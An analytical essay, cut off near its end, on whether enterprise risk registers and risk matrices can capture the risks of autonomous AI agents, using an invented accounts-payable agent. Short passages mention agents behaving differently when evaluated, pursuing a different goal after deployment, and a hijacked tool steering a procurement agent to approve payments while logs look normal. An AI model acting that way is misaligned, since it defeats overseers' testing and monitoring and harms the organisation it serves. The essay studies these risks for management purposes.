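# Can Enterprise Risk Registers Represent the Risks of Autonomous AI Agents?

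## Risk registers, risk matrices and AI agents

A risk register is an organization's record of the risks it has identified. In each row, or entry, a risk manager describes something that might happen, estimates how likely and how serious it is, and notes what the organization will do about it and who is responsible. Registers tend to have similar columns, whether they are kept in spreadsheets or specialised software. Organizations now also run AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools, often with little supervision. Whether a register can represent the risks of these agents depends on the assumptions behind those columns.

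### What a register is for

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a risk register template. The report, numbered IR 8286r1, replaced an October 2020 version in December 2025. It is about cybersecurity, but organizations can use its template to list cybersecurity risks alongside financial, legal and operational ones.

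The report uses the US Office of Management and Budget's definition of risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". This is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes good outcomes. One of the sample entries, for example, concerns the savings from moving personnel systems to a cloud provider. The definition also ties every risk to an objective of the organization, so a software fault that affects no objective is not a risk under this definition.

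A register's main use is to carry information upward. The people who run a single system fill in its register, and officers above them merge similar entries, make the scales consistent and decide what to pass on. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, describes how this process produces an enterprise risk profile, a selection of the most significant risks that executives use to decide where to spend. Cybersecurity is one of dozens of risk types they must consider. In the main report's sample enterprise register, Quinn and colleagues list an attack on gullible employees alongside retiring staff and tariffs that cut into sales. An entry about software therefore has to make sense to someone who knows nothing about that software and must weigh the risk against a staff shortage.

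### The fields of an entry

Each entry in the template begins with an identifying number and a priority, followed by a description of the risk. Quinn and colleagues insist that the description be specific enough to analyze. Instead of "I'm worried about floods", they would have a manager write that a hurricane could cause a storm surge, flood the data center, damage critical file servers and cost the business revenue during the outage. The category groups the entry with others on the same theme, such as access control or contingency planning, so that more senior officers can merge them.

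Three cells hold the assessment. Likelihood is an estimate of the probability that the scenario will occur, and impact is an analysis of the consequences if it does. Both take things as they stand, with existing controls in place and no further response. The exposure rating combines the two. In their glossary Quinn and colleagues define exposure loosely, as the combination of likelihood and impact, and in a footnote they give the formula:

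exposure = probability that the risk occurs × total loss if it occurs

A 10% chance of losing $200,000 gives an exposure of $20,000. The completed sample register in the same report differs slightly because it rates impact on a scale instead of in dollars. A computer stolen from the reception area has a likelihood of .75 and an impact of .1, which multiply to 7.5%, or "Low". Ransomware that shuts down the financial systems has .9 for both, which the table rounds to 80%, or "High". These percentages are scores, not probabilities. The priorities follow the scores exactly, with the ransomware first and the stolen computer last.

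The remaining cells describe the organization's response to the risk. It can respond to an unwelcome risk in one of four ways: accept it, transfer part of it to someone else (usually an insurer), mitigate it with controls, or avoid it by making sure it does not occur, which may mean giving up the activity. In the sample register, the organization accepts the risk of a stolen computer at no cost, spends $125,000 on insurance against a natural disaster, and spends $3.7 million on separating its networks and improving its backups against ransomware. The entry also has a status and a risk owner, the person accountable for the risk. The organization can add a column for residual risk, which is the risk left after the response. Longer reasoning goes into a separate risk detail record.

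### The register and the matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of impact along the other. The manager finds the row and column for a risk, and the cell where they meet gives its priority. For instance, a "High" likelihood and a "Low" impact might give a "Low" priority. The matrix is one way to fill in a single field of the risk register, the exposure column. The two are easy to confuse because the cell's label ends up in the register.

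Quinn and colleagues print an alternative just below their matrix, a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing at least a given sum of money. Their fictional organization has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year. A manager could enter that figure in the register without drawing a matrix, so a register can be used without one. Quinn and colleagues prefer quantitative methods, though they grant that these may not always be possible.

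An objection to risk matrices may therefore not apply to the rest of the register. If coarse bands can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, the exposure cell is wrong, but the description, response and owner may all be fine. Matrices and registers are still connected, because organizations base rules on the score. In one example from the report, senior officials order the organization to avoid any risk that rates High on both scales wherever the cost exceeds $500,000. Under such a rule, a bad score leads directly to a bad decision, without further judgment. Quinn and colleagues also allow an organization to set a minimum exposure below which a risk need not be entered in the register, so a risk that is scored much too low can be left out.

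### What makes a system an AI agent

AI agents have no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The framework instead lists common features: an agent has some independence in planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps toward a goal that a user sets. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as having at least one generative AI model, the kind of model behind chatbots, and "scaffolding" software that connects the model to tools so that it can take "discretionary actions". Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

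A chatbot and an agent may use the same model, but a person reads the chatbot's output and decides what to do, while an agent can act on its output itself. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, it gives its user a wrong number, but an agent may also pay the invoice. NIST limits its request to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously.

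Scripted automation also acts on the world, and companies have used it for decades, but a programmer fixes its steps beforehand. A payment script might compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, pay if all three agree, and stop if they do not. If the purchase order number is missing, the script cannot continue. An agent might search old emails for the number, write to the supplier, or choose the order that looks closest. Companies use agents because they can take steps that nobody specified, but this also creates the difficulty for risk managers.

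IMDA observes that most agents in companies are hybrids, with fixed rules for some steps and discretion for others. It also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent could have wide discretion over how to search a set of files but no power to alter any of them. Action-space and autonomy are both already large in some uses. NIST noted, when announcing a program of agent standards, that agents can work on their own for hours, debug code, manage email and shop for goods.

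Governments have so far told organizations to assess AI agents with the tools they have. IMDA treats the risk of an agent as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that raise each. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends managing AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks instead of building a separate discipline. But it also warns that complex models can behave in ways that even their creators did not foresee, which makes it hard to assess the security risks fully before deployment.

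### An invented example: the accounts-payable agent

The running example in this section is a fictitious manufacturer, with fictitious figures, that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent handles 1,000 invoices a month in about 20 steps each, or about 20,000 steps a month and 240,000 a year. The steps include opening the email, reading the amount and bank details, finding the supplier in the database, looking for a matching purchase order, checking for duplicates, booking the cost to an account, and scheduling the payment. The agent can change supplier records, including bank details, and release payments without anyone's approval.

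This case looks risky on IMDA's factors. The impact is higher because payments leave little room for error, the agent can alter data as well as read it, and a payment to the wrong account is hard to reverse. The likelihood is higher because the agent follows a long chain of steps, has discretion over them and receives a stream of email from outside. The company has also gone against the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That guidance describes a similar scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's name while the logs look normal.

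A competent risk manager, working through the NIST template, might write this first entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID and priority | 14; priority 3 |
| Description | A fraudulent email that imitates a supplier leads the accounts-payable agent, which can edit supplier records without approval, to replace the supplier's bank details. The company then pays genuine invoices into a fraudster's account and loses the money. |
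| Category | Access control |
| Likelihood | .2 |
| Impact | $150,000 |
| Exposure rating | $30,000 (Moderate) |
| Response type and cost | Mitigate; $12,000 |
| Response description | A clerk telephones the supplier, on a number already on file, before any change of bank details takes effect. |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
| Status | Open |

The manager set the likelihood at .2 because the company's human clerks fell for an email of this kind once in the five years before the company started using the agent. The impact is roughly what the company pays a large supplier before anyone notices that the money has gone to the wrong place. The manager expects the telephone call to cut the likelihood to .05, which would leave a residual exposure of $7,500. The call would remove $22,500 of exposure for $12,000, so the company goes ahead with it. The entry ranks below ransomware and above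 a stolen laptop in the company's register.

This entry is good by ordinary standards because it describes a definite chain of events, has an owner, and includes arithmetic that supports the decision. An entry consisting only of "AI risk: High" would be easy to criticise, but we could conclude nothing about registers from its failure.

### Three senses of "represent"

Whether this entry represents the risk depends on what the word means, and three meanings are in play.

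- **Naming.** The risk has an entry. Someone who reads the register learns that the agent might pay a fraudster, and can find out who is responsible.
- **Ranking.** The organization has ordered the entry correctly against the others. The agent's $30,000 really does belong below the ransomware and above the laptop.
- **Guiding.** The entry leads to a sound decision. Here that means the telephone call is worth its price, and that the company would not do better to take away the agent's power to edit bank details.

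A register can do one of these well and another badly. A company might name a risk but rank it badly, as when a manager copies a likelihood from human clerks and the agent is ten times as easy to fool. The guidance can still be right when the ranking is poor, because the call to the supplier may be worth making whether the exposure is $30,000 or $300,000. Even with a perfect ranking, the guidance can fail if the manager has picked a control that does not work. Naming is the least demanding of the three, but it is still useful because it gives the risk an owner, whom somebody will ask about it at the next review.

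### The argument against registers

The case against using registers for AI agents makes a short argument:

1. An entry represents a risk only if five assumptions hold.
2. AI agents break those assumptions.
3. Registers therefore cannot represent the risks of AI agents.

Quinn and colleagues do not list the assumptions as such, but each one lies behind something they tell managers to do.

**Someone can describe the scenario in advance.** The description field calls for a specific chain of events, and the manager cannot estimate anything until it is filled in. But an agent chooses its own steps, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated and turn minor errors into major ones. The manufacturer's entry covers a fraudulent email because people have seen such emails before, but it does not cover whatever the agent may do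 when a purchase order is missing.

**The likelihood has a stated unit.** Quinn and colleagues ask for a consistent time frame across entries, although their own sample register lists likelihoods like .75 without a time period. The .2 in the manufacturer's entry doesn't have one either, though its author meant a year. Someone who tests the agent will more naturally count failures per invoice or per step, which are very different quantities when the company has 12,000 invoices and 240,000 steps a year. IMDA adds that a mistake at one step can spread and grow through later ones, so a rate per step may not convert simply into a rate per invoice.

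**The likelihood of a risk may be hard to estimate for a new agent.** Quinn and colleagues say estimating likelihood is "often difficult" even for ordinary systems, and suggest that managers use experiments, past events and the experience of similar organizations. A new agent has few past events to learn from. Experiments may also mislead, because an agent may change its behavior when it is being evaluated, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre. An agent might also do well in every test because the tests resemble its training, then pursue a different goal when its work changes.

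**Passing risk registers up through an organization relies on managers being able to assess entries separately and then combine them.** Quinn and colleagues recognize that this has limits. If one entry covers a website outage and another covers an outage of the customer help desk, they suggest that a third may be needed for both happening at once. But if the manufacturer also gives its purchasing and bookkeeping to agents that run on the same model, one flaw in the model could affect three entries together, and each agent might treat the others' mistakes as fact.

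A risk register entry for an AI agent can become outdated before its next review. The register that Quinn and colleagues present describes risks at a single point in time, so they pair it with continual monitoring. Agents can change quickly and with little notice. If a vendor replaces the model or an employee connects another tool, the entry describes a system that the company no longer runs. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's procurement scenario, the organization had checked the agent's permissions only once, at initial deployment.

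The argument is valid if "represent" keeps one meaning throughout, but the meaning tends to shift in the first premise. An assumption may be needed to rank a risk but not to name it. Suppose nobody can say how often the manufacturer's agent will fall for a fraudulent email. The .2 is then a guess, and so is the entry's place between the ransomware and the laptop. The entry would still exist, the head of accounts payable would still own it, and the telephone call might still be a good idea. But if nobody can describe a scenario, there is no entry to rank or act on.

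## What a likelihood-times-impact score can and cannot rank

A wrong likelihood estimate misplaces an entry in the register, and managers are more likely to make one for a new AI agent than for a familiar hazard. But scoring risks in bands can misplace entries even when every estimate is correct. This problem affects fires and strikes as much as software, and critics of risk matrices described it long before companies ran agents. A company can remove much of the problem by changing how it fills in the exposure column. The manufacturer's entry for its accounts-payable agent already avoids the worst of it, because the manager multiplied .2 by $150,000 instead of two ranks.

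### A strike and a fire

Suppose the manufacturer scores its other risks on a grid with five equal bands of likelihood, from 0 to 100%, and five equal bands of loss, from $0 to $10 million. A manager multiplies a risk's two band numbers to get a score from 1 to 25. Two of these risks have nothing to do with AI, and the managers know the true likelihood and loss for both.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Bands | Score | Expected loss |
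|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at the warehouse | 39% | $3.9 million | 2 and 2 | 4 | about $1.5 million |
| Fire in the paint shop | 5% | $8.1 million | 1 and 5 | 5 | about $0.4 million |

The fire ranks higher, although the strike's expected loss (its likelihood multiplied by its loss) is almost four times as large. The estimates are exact, so the bands cause the error. The strike's likelihood of 39% and loss of $3.9 million are both almost at the top of their bands, but each scores 2, the same as 21% or $2.1 million would. The fire's loss scores 5 although it is barely inside the top band, and its likelihood scores 1, as a likelihood of 19% would.

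With equal bands that start at zero, multiplying the score by $400,000 (20% of $2 million) gives the largest expected loss that could fall in that cell. This is $1.6 million for the strike's cell and $2 million for the fire's. The score therefore ranks risks by the maximum for their cell, even though the strike's expected loss is close to its maximum and the fire's is far below its own.

### Why bands misrank risks

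*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known general analysis of such errors. Cox found that a typical matrix correctly and unambiguously ranks only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%.

A small grid with three equal bands on each scale shows why the share is so low. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other cells are yellow. The colors don't rank two risks of the same color. They rank two risks of different colors with certainty only if every possible risk in the higher color is larger than every possible risk in the lower one, which on this grid is true only of red and green. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, about 12% of random pairs have one red and one green member. All other pairs either tie or get an order that might be wrong.

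Risks that differ enormously can get the same score, which Cox calls range compression. One scale for oil companies labels every loss above $20 million "catastrophic" and scores it 6. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what BP lost in the Macondo blowout, therefore scores the same as a loss of just over $20 million. The example comes from *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT of a 2013 conference paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel.

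A risk matrix can rate a risk with a smaller expected loss above one with a larger expected loss. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains the geometric cause. On a plot of likelihood against loss, risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because likelihood has to fall as loss rises. The cells have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curve has to cut through cells. Some risks above the curve therefore fall in a lower-rated cell than some risks below it. Narrower bands make these errors smaller, but no grid of rectangles can follow the curve.

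Cox then set three conditions to test what a matrix could still get right. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small increase in likelihood and impact must not move a risk directly from green to red. Equal risks should have the same color, at least at the extremes. Cox proved that a matrix can meet these conditions only if its entire left column and bottom row are green. A three-by-three or four-by-four grid with three colors then has only one possible pattern.

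The green bottom row holds the least likely risks at every level of loss, so a matrix that meets Cox's conditions has to color a rare catastrophe green. On the manufacturer's grid, that row covers probabilities up to 20%, so a 15% chance of losing $10 million would be green. This follows from measuring risk by expected loss, and a board worried about disasters might reasonably want a different measure.

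### When the matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox's harshest result concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. For these, Cox wrote, a matrix can be "worse than useless". Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, set out the construction. It uses a two-by-two grid that rates a risk high if both likelihood and severity are high, low if both are low, and medium if they differ. All the risks obey one rule:

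likelihood = z − severity

Let both scales run from 0 to 1 with the dividing line at .5, and let z, the sum of likelihood and severity, be .75. A risk with a severity of .05 then has a likelihood of .7. The grid rates it medium, and the product is .035. A risk with a severity of .35 has a likelihood of .4. The grid rates it low, but the product is .14, four times as large. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, and the nearly equal pairs are in the low cell. No medium risk has a product above .125, and no low risk has one below it. A manager who used the grid to order a medium risk and a low one would therefore be wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

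Vatanpour and colleagues point out that this pattern is probably common, because organizations work hardest to prevent the most serious hazards, which makes them rare. A company that lets an agent make small payments freely but holds large ones for approval will create the same pattern among the agent's errors.

The paper also tested the idea on twelve real infections that a patient might catch from donated blood in Canada, using frequencies from between 1987 and 1996. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix, which had logarithmic scales, showed clear range compression, with risks that differed a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3, all rated low. But it did not rate any of the twelve infections above a larger one. To produce an error, the researchers had to generate extra points from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these invented hazards, with risks of 0.21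 and 0.5, were rated medium, while a real virus with a fitted risk of 10 was rated low. The failure is therefore possible with realistic numbers, but the paper describes its practical scope as limited.

### Multiplying ranks is not multiplying quantities

The band numbers are a separate problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) relies on S. S. Stevens's 1946 classification of measurement scales. Multiplication makes sense on a ratio scale, such as dollars or probability, where 4 is twice 2. The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as places in a race, give only an order. If "likely" is band 4 and "unlikely" is band 2, "likely" is not necessarily twice as probable, and multiplying either band number by an impact rank gives a product with no unit.

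A likelihood-times-impact score can rank the same two risks differently depending on how the bands are numbered. Some organizations number their five bands so that 5 is worst, and others so that 1 is worst. Both systems put the bands in the correct order. Suppose one risk is in the middle band on both scales, and another is a rare catastrophe, in the lowest likelihood band and the highest impact band. Under either system, the middling risk scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the catastrophe scores 5. The middling risk ranks as worse if high scores are bad, and the catastrophe ranks as worse if low scores are bad.

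Multiplying the ranks is particularly unsuitable when each band is several times larger than the one below it, which is common. Suppose each step up either scale is a fivefold increase. A risk in likelihood band 1 and impact band 5 is then five times as large as one at the corresponding point in likelihood band 2 and impact band 3, but multiplication gives the larger risk a score of 5 and the smaller one a score of 6. Adding the ranks gives 6 and 5, the correct order. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, a risk consultant's defense of the method, adds the ranks and says that multiplying them would give the same priorities, but the two methods rank this pair of risks in opposite orders.

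Methods for combining ratings vary, with little explanation. The car industry's safety standard adds three ranks, according to Krisper, while the engineering method failure mode and effects analysis multiplies them, as do some scores for AI agents. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army grid that weights consequence at .6 and likelihood at .4 without saying why. Krisper notes that if an organization multiplies ratings from scales that start at 0, a single 0 makes the whole score 0, however high the other ratings are.

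Krisper collects 24 problems and sorts them by stage: four arise when assessors choose which factors to consider, eight when they rate them, four when they combine the ratings, six when they rank the results, and two when they make decisions. One example compares oil leaks. A car that leaks half a liter a week gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. A plane that leaks 100 liters every six months gets 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, for a score of 4. The car ranks higher even though it loses only 26 liters a year and the plane loses 200. Krisper puts the car's annual loss at about 100 liters, which understates the difference.

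Krisper concludes that organizations should replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Krisper's research group is developing one such method, which may partly explain this enthusiasm, but Krisper concedes that several of the problems would remain. Assessors can overlook a factor whether they use bands or dollars. They may also wait years to learn whether an estimate was accurate, and many of them will have left the company by then.

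These remaining problems are the ones that agents make worse. If the manufacturer replaced every band in its register with a probability and a sum of money, the strike would move above the fire, where it belongs. But the company would still have no entry for an agent action that nobody foresaw, and no better evidence for the 0.2 in the entry it does have.

### Matrices in published practice

Errors that are possible in theory might be rare when people use matrices carefully. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for evidence in the petroleum industry, where several standards bodies recommend matrices. According to JPT, they searched a database of engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527. They excluded 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as a best practice and showed one in use, and removed those that repeated an example, which left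 30 papers.

Most of the papers colored their cells inconsistently, so some red cells held smaller risks than some yellow ones. Five of the thirty numbered their scales from the top and the rest from the bottom. That choice can reverse a ranking, as with the middling risk and the catastrophe. The three researchers also varied the width of the bands. In all but one of the arrangements they tried, the order of the risks depended on the widths, and small changes could reorder the risks substantially. They knew of no established rule for choosing the widths, and many engineers use whatever is in the company manual.

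Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel selected papers that promote matrices, so their results describe matrices that advocates were willing to publish, which are probably better than average. *The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same thirty papers, adds that none of them discussed alternatives or weighed the pros and cons. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. They also did not show that the companies in question made worse decisions. None of the thirty papers contained enough figures to calculate how far its matrix distorted the risks.

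### How people read a matrix

The executives who read a risk matrix often did not draw it up, and they can make their own mistakes in reading it. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in the UK, using matrices modeled on the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of threats to the country. The register has five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and each band covers likelihoods about five times those of the band below.

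In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about two imaginary flood risks. Some saw an ordinary matrix, some a matrix with square cells, some a matrix whose cells grew larger toward the top right, and some a short paragraph of text. They answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. The average scores were 7.60 for the ordinary matrix, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the one with growing cells and 7.21 for the text. Only the group that saw growing cells scored significantly higher than the text group, by about half a question. Participants could find information well enough, averaging above 6 out of 8 on easier questions such as which risk was more likely, but they had trouble working out how much larger one risk was than another.

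The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels. Half saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and the other half saw the same bands numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The group with labels 1 to 5 averaged 7.61 out of 18 and the other group averaged 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The difference shrank only slightly when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the labels. Telling people that each level is five times the last evidently does not stop them from treating levels numbered 1 to 5 as evenly spaced.

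Even the better group got more than 40% of the questions wrong. But the participants were members of the public, and only 359 of the 1,260 people in the second analysis were familiar with matrices. Sutherland and colleagues caution that experienced users may perform differently, but they also cite evidence that professionals can have difficulty. In a survey of ecologists, 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic ones.

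Color also affects people's choices. In studies that the Winton Centre at Cambridge summarized in a leaflet, people favored measures that moved a risk from one color to another, and highly numerate people showed this bias the most. A manager with the same bias might pay more for a control that moves a risk just over the line from red to yellow than for one that reduces a risk twice as much but leaves it red. The Winton Centre recommends leaving color out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

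### The same expected loss, and a very different risk

Suppose the manufacturer gives up bands and ranks its risks by expected loss, using accurate figures. Each year, its accounts-payable agent pays about 100 invoices twice, and the company loses $300 each time, for a total of $30,000. Each year there is also a 1-in-500 chance that a criminal takes control of the agent and steals $15 million, three times the company's reserves, which is also an expected loss of $30,000. The register would rank these two risks as equal, alongside the fraudulent email.

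A finance director would not treat the two risks as equal. If the duplicate payments are independent of one another, they will cost about $30,000 in almost every year, and the company can budget for that. The theft has a 1 in 500 chance each year of bankrupting the company and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost over many years is of little use to a company that may not survive that long. A loss exceedance curve, which Quinn and colleagues offer as an alternative to the matrix, would separate the two risks because it would show that the chance of losing $5 million or more in a year is practically zero for the duplicate payments and 0.2% for the theft.

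Wall argues that likelihood and outcome leave out how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid losses of different sizes, and adds a value function to represent these preferences. In an example about earthquake damage over 20 years, the same cost forecast is a significant or an insignificant risk depending on how high costs must be before the decision maker regards them as a loss.

The function that Wall chooses is a poor guide to ruin, though. It comes from research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people actually respond to gains and losses, and it flattens out as losses grow:

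value of a loss = −λ × (size of the loss)^γ, with γ less than 1

λ is a constant that makes losses weigh more than gains. If γ is 0.7, as in Wall's earthquake example, and every dollar lost counts as a loss, the theft would matter only about 15% as much as the duplicate payments. People may well feel that way about a remote disaster, but a company that cannot survive losing $15 million needs a function that becomes steeper as losses approach its reserves, or a limit on how much it can lose at once.

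The matrix has a modest advantage over a single exposure figure here, because it would put the duplicate payments and the theft in opposite corners, making it clear that they are different kinds of risk. A register also keeps likelihood and impact in separate columns, but the difference between the two risks is lost when someone sorts by the exposure column or writes a rule that depends on it alone.

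### The case for keeping matrices

Cox advises using risk matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", and accepts, in a passage that Talbot quotes, that they are too widespread and convenient for most organizations to want to give up. Vatanpour and colleagues oppose abandoning matrices wholesale, and ask that they inform decisions but not determine them.

Talbot is more positive, arguing that a matrix gives people in a workshop something to debate and keeps them on topic, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot sees a matrix as only a rough order of priority, so it matters little whether a risk ranks third or fourth as long as somebody deals with it. Talbot also insists on precise descriptions of each risk and each band, and says that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix by itself. Talbot helped build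 a software product that produces risk matrices, and so has an interest in the matter.

In one of Talbot's invented examples, a pipe is leaking in an office kitchen. The assessors think it unlikely that anyone will slip on the water and be hurt, but then find in old incident reports that this has happened more than seven times in ten years, and raise the rating from "Very Low" to "Low". Talbot adds that the company should probably call a plumber anyway, since the repair costs so little. The procedure corrected a bad estimate here, although the right decision hardly depended on the ranking. The assessors could make that correction because they had ten years of reports, whereas a team rating a new agent can have an equally good discussion without any past incidents to check its estimate against.

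Talbot's reply to Cox is weaker on the question of ranking. Talbot says that no tool can reliably compare more than a small fraction of random pairs of hazards. Uncertain estimates do limit every method, but two hazards with known likelihoods and losses always have a definite order by expected loss, and the bands can still get that order wrong. Rough priority can also do harm when a rule depends on the score. It matters a good deal if the strike drops off the list that goes to the board and the fire stays on it, even if whether a risk is third or fourth may not matter otherwise. Bratvold told a conference that matrices "mean we are having the wrong conversation" after practitioners there defended them as at least good for communication, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

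An organization can also repair its matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands with explicit numbers, such as a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year at one site. These numbers specify what the band means, including the period and place, but risks near the edges of a band can still be ranked in the wrong order. For public hazard warnings, where forecasters can supply a probability for each level of severity, *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) derives the warning level from those probabilities and provides a way to evaluate the warnings afterward. That approach suits hazards that forecasters can predict and then observe many times. The manufacturer's human clerks fell for one fraudulent email in five years, which would be too little data to evaluate forecasts of that risk.

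A company can also drop the matrix and keep the register, so Cox's results are no reason to give up registers.

### Records for the auditor

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argues in *The risk management of nothing* (2009) that the security enterprise risk management provides is at best limited to certain states of the world and at worst illusory. Better arithmetic would not resolve his criticism, because it applies to the whole system of registers, controls and sign-offs, with or without a matrix.

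Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) quotes Power's argument at length. Power thinks that the standard frameworks took their design from accounting, and so favor whatever leaves a trail of documents. Staff work hard to produce this evidence, but the work is comfortable because it concerns the organization's own routines and lets people feel that they have followed legitimate principles. Power describes the auditability of the controls as "a defence against anxiety". Imagining what else might go wrong is less comfortable, and staff have to fit it into the same working hours. Power adds that such systems assess each part of an organization separately and miss the connections between the parts.

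This is an interpretation of how organizations behave, and Power does not claim it is true of all of them. Power's later essay, *Artefacts of risk management*, describes people who sometimes resist the pressure to make their work auditable and sometimes give in to it. Accountability is also a benefit. The head of accounts payable owns the entry about the fraudulent email, so they have a reason to make sure the clerk telephones suppliers.

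The manufacturer's entry could easily go the way Power fears. An auditor can confirm that it has an owner, a score, a response and a budget of $12,000, and can check the telephone log for evidence that the clerk made the calls. The likelihood of .2 would also pass, because the manager can point to the one fraud in five years that it came from. But that record covers the human clerks who used to do the job, and the audit would not require anyone to ask how often the agent falls for such an email.

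## Compounding errors and the unit in which likelihood is counted

The manufacturer's entry gives a likelihood of .2 but no time period. This does little harm when the risk is a fraudulent email, because most readers will assume the figure is for one year. It matters much more for the agent's own mistakes, which can happen at any of thousands of steps a month. The standard engineering definition of reliability, which Lin and Zhang (2025) quote in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, requires a system to work "under stated conditions for a specified period of time".

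### One error rate, four likelihoods

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 steps the agent makes a harmful error that nobody notices at the time. It might copy an old price into a supplier's record, for example. To find the chance of at least one such error in n steps, start with the chance of none. If p is the chance of an error at one step, the agent gets that step right with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, it gets two in a row right with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Therefore:

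chance of at least one error in n steps = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the manufacturer, and supposes that each error costs $1,500 by the time someone corrects it.

| Unit | Steps | Chance of at least one error | Chance × $1,500 | Expected errors | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 | 0.01% | $0.15 | 0.0001 | $0.15 |
| Invoice | 20 | 0.2% | $3 | 0.002 | $3 |
| Month | 20,000 | 86% | about $1,300 | 2 | $3,000 |
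| Year | 240,000 | almost 100% | $1,500 | 24 | $36,000 |

On the company's five-band likelihood grid, a manager could honestly score this error in the lowest band, "very rare", using the likelihood per step, or in the highest, "almost certain", using the likelihood per month. If the manager enters the likelihood per step, the exposure is 15 cents, which would fall below any minimum for inclusion in the register.

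The yearly exposure of $1,500 is also far too low. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot show whether the agent makes one error a year or 24. Multiplying probability by cost works for events that happen at most once in the period, such as the loss of a data center in a hurricane. For recurring errors, the manager should multiply the cost of one error by the expected number of errors, n × p. That gives $36,000 a year, which ranks the agent's ordinary mistakes above the fraudulent email at $30,000.

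### Clusters and repairs

The 86% figure assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that all 24 errors come from one supplier with an unusual invoice layout, which sends 24 invoices a year, all in January. The agent still averages one error per 10,000 steps, but a randomly chosen month has only a 1 in 12 chance of containing any. The expected number is still 24 a year, because expected numbers add up whether or not the errors are related. A manager who records the expected number can therefore rank the entry without knowing how the errors cluster.

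Agents' failures do cluster. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports how an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 did on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had a 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. If the manufacturer's errors cluster in the same way, a clerk could remove many of them by taking over a few kinds of invoice.

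Agents also notice and repair some of their mistakes, so p should count only the errors that remain. An agent that makes a mistake in 1 of 1,000 steps and fixes 90% of its mistakes leaves an error in 1 of 10,000 steps. If it fixed only 80%, twice as many errors would remain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) suggests that agents can complete longer tasks than before mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use.

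### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The formula also assumes that p is the same at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar assumption to explain METR's data. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unsupervised. A month of invoices would not count as a month-long task either, because METR treats separate problems as one short task done many times.

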